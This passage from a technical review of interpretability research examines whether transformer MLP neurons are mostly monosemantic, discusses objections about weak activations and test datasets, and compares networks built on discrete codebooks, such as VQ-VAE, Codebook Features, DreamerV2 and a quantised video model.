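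p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features, and hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is on overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be on together after controlling for the other features, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture gives mostly positive couplings within a group, and shattering gives negative ones.

Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias from one autoencoder. It also found a curve nobody had looked for, which relates to error and imprecision in scientific measurements. However, the comparison of measures used only nine features, and Bhalla and colleagues describe such grouping as a workaround until autoencoders can represent curves directly.

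### The return to neurons

Studying neurons avoids reconstruction error, because no second network replaces the model's own activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. The usual objection to studying neurons had been that too many of them take part in every computation, but about 100 were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. Similarly, 28 neurons perform most of the addition in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

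Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, goes further, arguing that the classic evidence for superposition was misread. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car as a combination of neurons, which later neurons would read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. This is a serious objection, since superposition is supposed to store features for later use. Cammarata also found a simpler explanation for the cat-and-car neuron, which is that it detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

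Researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the architecture that later designs corrected. With those corrections and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions used coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, they should have mixed unrelated concepts in single neurons instead.

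The main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. About 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixtures arise as neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", so its inputs are related even though the last does not contain "iy".

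In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

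They then counted how many different roles each neuron plays. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. A mode is therefore defined by the neuron's role in the network, regardless of whether the texts that activate it look alike to a person. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some remained polysemantic.

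Finally, AI research agents experimented on the neurons and described each one in words. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model that had read the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair.
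- The agents wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy to pass because random text is rarely about the right topic. The second is harder because the simulation has to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token.

### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) classified neurons by their output instead of their input. It used the J-lens, a tool for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers, to interpret the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*), so it estimates a vector's typical effect rather than its effect in one particular sentence.

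One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the word "John" both in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automated description of when it activates does not mention "John".

A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. The architecture explains part of this consistency, since a neuron can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the same vector. But the vector itself also rarely mixed unrelated concepts, although superposition would lead one to expect such mixtures. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

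Some questions about a neuron cannot be answered from outputs alone. For example, explaining why the model promotes "John" also requires knowing which context activated the neuron. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some of the information about whether a text is harmful therefore probably lies outside the selected neurons.

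### Weak activations and larger models

How many concepts a neuron seems to represent depends on how weak an activation one counts. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the time. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most important for one concept also responded to others, and that different concepts tended to produce separate ranges of activation with little overlap. If a neuron had activations of 8 to 10 for one concept and 3 to 5 for another, examining only its strongest activations would reveal only the first concept.

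Tigges and colleagues have a partial answer, because removing weak activations did little damage. But Bushnaq's point about loss applies too, since a 2.9% increase may cancel a good deal of training. The result also depends on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 were dense, meaning every token passes through the whole MLP.

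| Dense model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have a single function, but a full account of one prediction in a large dense model could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

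The figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also leaves out an expert that processes every token. The original experiment kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left this shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the proportion kept to about 18%. If one ranks all the active neurons together, 12% are enough.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert a limited range of tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means clustering instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

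### The choice of text

A neuron can also look simple because the test texts never activate its other functions. Shone and Dunlap list this among the older objections, citing a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes the same objection to the Goodfire studies. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, and explanations that hold for familiar text may fail in those cases.

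The post proposes testing neurons on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and on tokens known to cause strange behaviour. It also suggests testing them on sequences from a newly invented random process with hidden states, which a model can predict only by learning the pattern from the prompt. These sequences would connect the neuron studies to the work on belief states, where the correct internal quantity is known.

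These results only partly answer this objection. The agents' texts went beyond the 10-billion-token corpus, but they were stronger examples of what each neuron was already known to detect. The second study by Shone and Dunlap comes closer to answering it, because neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Neither result covers the range of unusual text requested in the post.

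Other researchers doubted how much the October essay changes, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Cammarata responded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

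Earlier work suggests that they do matter. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes features made of a few neurons that are active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, steering with these combinations worked better than steering with autoencoder features or a strong supervised method. Related features reused some of the same combinations. A single neuron may also be divisible. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) projected neurons' weights onto the vocabulary, which gives each word a score. For a coherent concept, a few words have extreme scores and most have scores near zero. They rotated the weights to make this pattern as strong as possible, which separated neurons into more interpretable directions.

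### What would still be distributed

Even if nearly every neuron has one main function, facts would still be distributed, because Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the "John" neuron contributed to at least two facts. This is a distributed code in Hinton and colleagues' sense. In Olah's terms, it is composition rather than superposition, because each neuron has its own meaning.

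The residual stream would also remain distributed. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so 458,752 neurons write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, or even linearly independent. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the stream for this kind of reason, but not among the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The paper also cites a result in which splitting a model's weights into components yielded fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons.

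A continuous variable could be distributed over neurons that each have a clear function. If one neuron responds to the early 1980s, another to the middle of the decade and a third to its end, researchers auditing the neurons would count each as having a single function. But the model might still represent 1983 only through the relative activity of the first two, as in coarse coding.

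## Networks built to use discrete codes

Audits of trained neurons do not show whether a network needs the values between its discrete states. Researchers can test this by building a network without those values and measuring how much its performance changes.

### Choosing from a codebook

The best-known method comes from van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. Their network compresses an input and then reconstructs it:

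1. An encoder turns the input, such as part of an image, into a vector z.
2. A quantiser compares z with a learned list of K vectors, the codebook, and finds the nearest one, e.
3. It discards z and passes on e.
4. A decoder reconstructs the input from e.

With 512 vectors in the codebook, each choice takes 9 bits. A 128 × 128 pixel image became a 32 × 32 grid of choices, or 9,216 bits instead of 393,216, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurred.

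Step 2 causes a problem in training. Suppose the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder produces z = (0.6, 0.5). The nearest code is (1, 0), and a tiny change in z would not alter the choice. The gradient with respect to z is therefore zero, and the encoder would learn nothing. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, ignores the quantiser when computing gradients. In code, the decoder receives

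z + sg(e − z)

where sg marks a quantity that the training algorithm treats as a constant. The value of this expression is e, but its derivative with respect to z is 1, so the decoder's gradient reaches the encoder unchanged. If that gradient is (1, −1), a step of size 0.1 moves z to (0.5, 0.6), and the nearest code is now (0, 1). These gradients are biased but work well in practice, according to *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021), and *Generative Models* (2026) still describes the same method.

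The codebook gets no gradient from the reconstruction, so the loss has two further terms:

L = reconstruction error + ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

The second term moves each code towards the encoder outputs assigned to it, much as k-means does. The third term keeps each encoder output close to its code. Training therefore pulls activations into clusters, whether or not the data themselves are clustered.

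Quantisation made performance only slightly worse in this first test. On small photographs, the network scored 4.67 bits per dimension, compared with 4.51 for a version with continuous variables (lower is better).

### Transformers with codebooks

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added codebooks to pretrained transformers and fine-tuned the whole network. Each codebook finds the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to an activation and replaces the activation with their sum. Each code is either absent or present at full strength, unlike a feature in a sparse autoencoder, which can have any strength. A selection of eight codes from 10,000 carries 91 bits, compared with 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers.

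One task used a finite state machine with 100 states, each leading to ten others with equal probability. The transformer saw each state as two separate digits. Tamkin and colleagues measured how often the sequences it generated followed valid transitions:

| Location of codebooks | Codes per activation | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 1 | 63.7% |
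| Attention heads and MLPs | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 128 | 95.8% |

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the MLPs could still write any values into the residual stream. With codebooks in both places, the network needed many codes to match the original. Choosing 128 codes out of 20,000 carries about 1,100 bits, which is a lot for an activation of 128 numbers, so using discrete codes hardly restricts what the activation can represent.

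In the network with one code per activation, Tamkin and colleagues found MLP codes that were active on particular states of the machine, with an average precision of 97.1%. At the same recall, the best single neurons averaged 70.5%. Replacing the MLP codes for one state with those for another moved the next-token predictions most of the way to those of the new state. However, this clearest match with the machine came from a network that followed it poorly, making valid transitions only 63.7% of the time. In later layers, different states often shared a code, mostly when they led to similar next tokens, as in the Othello networks that grouped boards by their legal next moves.

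Using discrete codes reduced accuracy more in language. A model with 410 million parameters predicted 50.5% of tokens in Wikipedia articles correctly. With eight codes per attention head, it predicted 46.7%, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Some codes had clear meanings, such as months after a preposition or names starting with B. These codes matched their patterns with much higher precision than the best neurons did, though the researchers had first selected codes that looked interpretable. Activating the codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned it from 7.5% to 95%.

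Even this network could represent a continuous variable. Tamkin and colleagues point out that it could use a different code for each level of a quantity, or several codes at once. For example, overlapping codes for temperature ranges would work like coarse coding.

### Agents with categorical simulators

Some agents learn a simulator of their environment, called a world model, and practise inside it. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, an agent whose world model describes each moment of a video game with 32 categorical variables of 32 values each. Each variable is written as a one-hot vector, in which the entry for the current value is 1 and the rest are 0, so together they form a list of 1,024 numbers with 32 ones. The world model also has a continuous recurrent vector, so only part of its state is discrete.

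Hafner and colleagues compared these categorical variables with the continuous Gaussian variables used in the previous Dreamer. The categorical version scored higher on 42 of 55 Atari games, lower on 8 and within 5% on the other 5. The median score was 1.64 with categorical variables and 1.08 with Gaussian ones, on a scale where 1 is the level of a professional player.

They suggested four possible reasons but did not test them:

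- Categorical variables can represent several distinct outcomes. If an enemy will turn either left or right, a categorical prediction can give each a probability of 50%, while a single Gaussian has to centre on a point between them.
- A list with few ones may help the agent generalise.
- Straight-through gradients may make training more stable.
- Games contain abrupt changes, such as entering a new room, which may suit discrete variables.

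The first reason concerns uncertainty about the next state, not whether the state itself is discrete.

Meyer, White and Machado (2023) compared discrete and continuous representations in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They trained autoencoders on images of small grid worlds in which an agent has to cross a gap in a wall or fetch a key, then trained simulators on the resulting representations. Simulators with one-hot codes predicted the agent's movements more accurately than those with continuous vectors, especially for rare events such as picking up the key. The advantage disappeared once the simulators were large enough.

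In their most informative experiment, Meyer and colleagues kept the information fixed and changed only its form. A quantiser chose one of 64 codes, and the simulator received either the number of the chosen code, as a one-hot vector of length 64, or the code itself, a vector of 64 real numbers. Both vectors identify the same choice, so the variable is discrete in either case, but the simulator did far better with the one-hot vector, which is a local code, than with the real-valued vector, which is a distributed one. They concluded that the benefit came from the sparse, binary form rather than from discreteness.

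The one-hot simulator also had a different loss function, but a separate check suggested that this mattered little. One-hot codes are both sparse and binary, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two properties. When the layout of the key world kept changing, agents earned an average reward of 866 per layout with dense continuous vectors, 1,033 with sparse continuous ones and 1,324 with one-hot codes, so sparsity may explain part of the gain from one-hot codes. The grid worlds are themselves discrete, which could also favour one-hot codes.

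Robot control provides a useful contrast because joint angles and speeds are continuous. Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, used a fixed codebook. For a number x from the encoder and an odd number of levels L, the quantiser computes

round(⌊L/2⌋ × tanh(x))

With five levels, the possible values are the integers from −2 to 2, and x = 0.8 gives round(2 × 0.66) = 1. The numbers were grouped in pairs, one with five levels and the other with three, so each pair had 15 possible codes.

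Scannell and colleagues found that discrete states worked better than continuous ones, and that a grid of discrete codes worked better than one-hot vectors. The second finding seems to contradict Meyer and colleagues, but the tasks differ. The grid preserves the order of the values, which one-hot vectors lose because they are all equally far apart (√2). Order matters more for a joint angle than for whether an agent has a key. The first finding is confounded because the discrete simulator learned by classification and the continuous one by regression.

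Both kinds of state are still in use. Scannell and colleagues report that in continuous control, TD-MPC2, an agent with continuous states, clearly outperforms DreamerV3, the categorical successor to DreamerV2. The two agents also differ in other ways, including whether they reconstruct their observations. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists continuous vectors and discrete tokens as separate current approaches.

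### Quantising a frozen video model

All these networks learned with the discrete code in place. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, instead applied a codebook to a finished network, V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that predicts hidden parts of a video as continuous vectors. Liu kept its weights fixed and quantised 75,264 of its vectors from 48 short videos, using eight codes. Only five codes remained in use. Each video then got the code that was most common among its vectors:

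| Action | Code 5 | Code 4 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery | 100% | – | – |
| High jump | 100% | – | – |
| Bowling | 90% | 10% | – |
| Kite flying | 90% | 10% | – |
| Marching | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Liu compared archery with bowling on grip, kite flying with high jump on object shape, and marching with archery on rhythm. All three comparisons were statistically significant (p-values of about 0.0001 or lower). Liu concluded that the model contains physical structure but represents the actions by graded differences within a shared region rather than by separate categories.

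The statistics do not support even the first part of this conclusion. Liu acknowledges that the tests treated vectors from the same video as independent, and that the real sample was nine or ten videos per action. With ten videos per action, archery and bowling differ by one video, and archery and marching differ by three. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives p-values of 1 and 0.21. The actions also differ in setting and background, so a larger sample would not isolate grip or rhythm.

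A trainable layer between the video model and the codebook could have created some of the structure in the symbols, though Liu also argues that all of it must come from the video model, because that model's weights never changed. The layer applies a linear map and rescales the result to length 1, and the only loss that Liu lists for it falls as vectors get closer to their codes. Such a layer can turn a smooth range into clusters. For example, if the linear map keeps a single number x, spread evenly from −1 to 1, rescaling gives x/|x|, which is always −1 or 1. The result also depended on the settings, since the codebook collapsed under two of the three that Liu tried.

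Even without that layer, the symbols could not show that the model's own representation was discrete, because the quantiser may have drawn boundaries through smooth data. Liu mentions this limitation, and Kolen's objection to imposed regions also applies here.

A finite state machine can easily be extracted from a continuous system. Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, extracted one by quantising a recurrent network that keeps an underwater platform in place against strong currents, even though the platform's position, speed and thrust are all continuous. About 70% of test runs cycled among some of the machine's main states. Each of these states corresponded to thrust at its limit, so the machine may have captured a real switching pattern in the control rather than discrete structure in the world.

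### Testing for discreteness with a codebook

A better test would vary the number of codes. If activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, seven well-placed codes leave an average squared error of 0.065, and 14 codes reduce it to 0.017. Each further doubling cuts it to about a quarter. If the activations form seven tight clusters, the error drops sharply at seven codes and changes little after that. Blair and Pollack used the same reasoning when they checked whether the number of states stabilized as they made the grid finer.

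The other requirement is that the network should still work when the codes replace its activations. Tamkin and colleagues trained attention codebooks while keeping the rest of the network frozen. Valid transitions on the state-machine task fell from 96.8% in the original network to 58.5%. The language model's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 31.2%, whereas fine-tuning the whole network had kept it at 46% to 47%. Training the codebooks only to reconstruct the activations lowered the two scores further, to 43.4% and 28.4%.

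The frozen networks therefore relied on differences between activations that the codebooks removed. Those differences could still be discrete, since an attention head may combine more discrete features than a few codes can express. The researchers also did not tune these runs thoroughly. The networks that did well after fine-tuning had adapted to the codes, so their results show that a transformer can learn to use a discrete code with a modest loss of performance, but not that it used one before fine-tuning.
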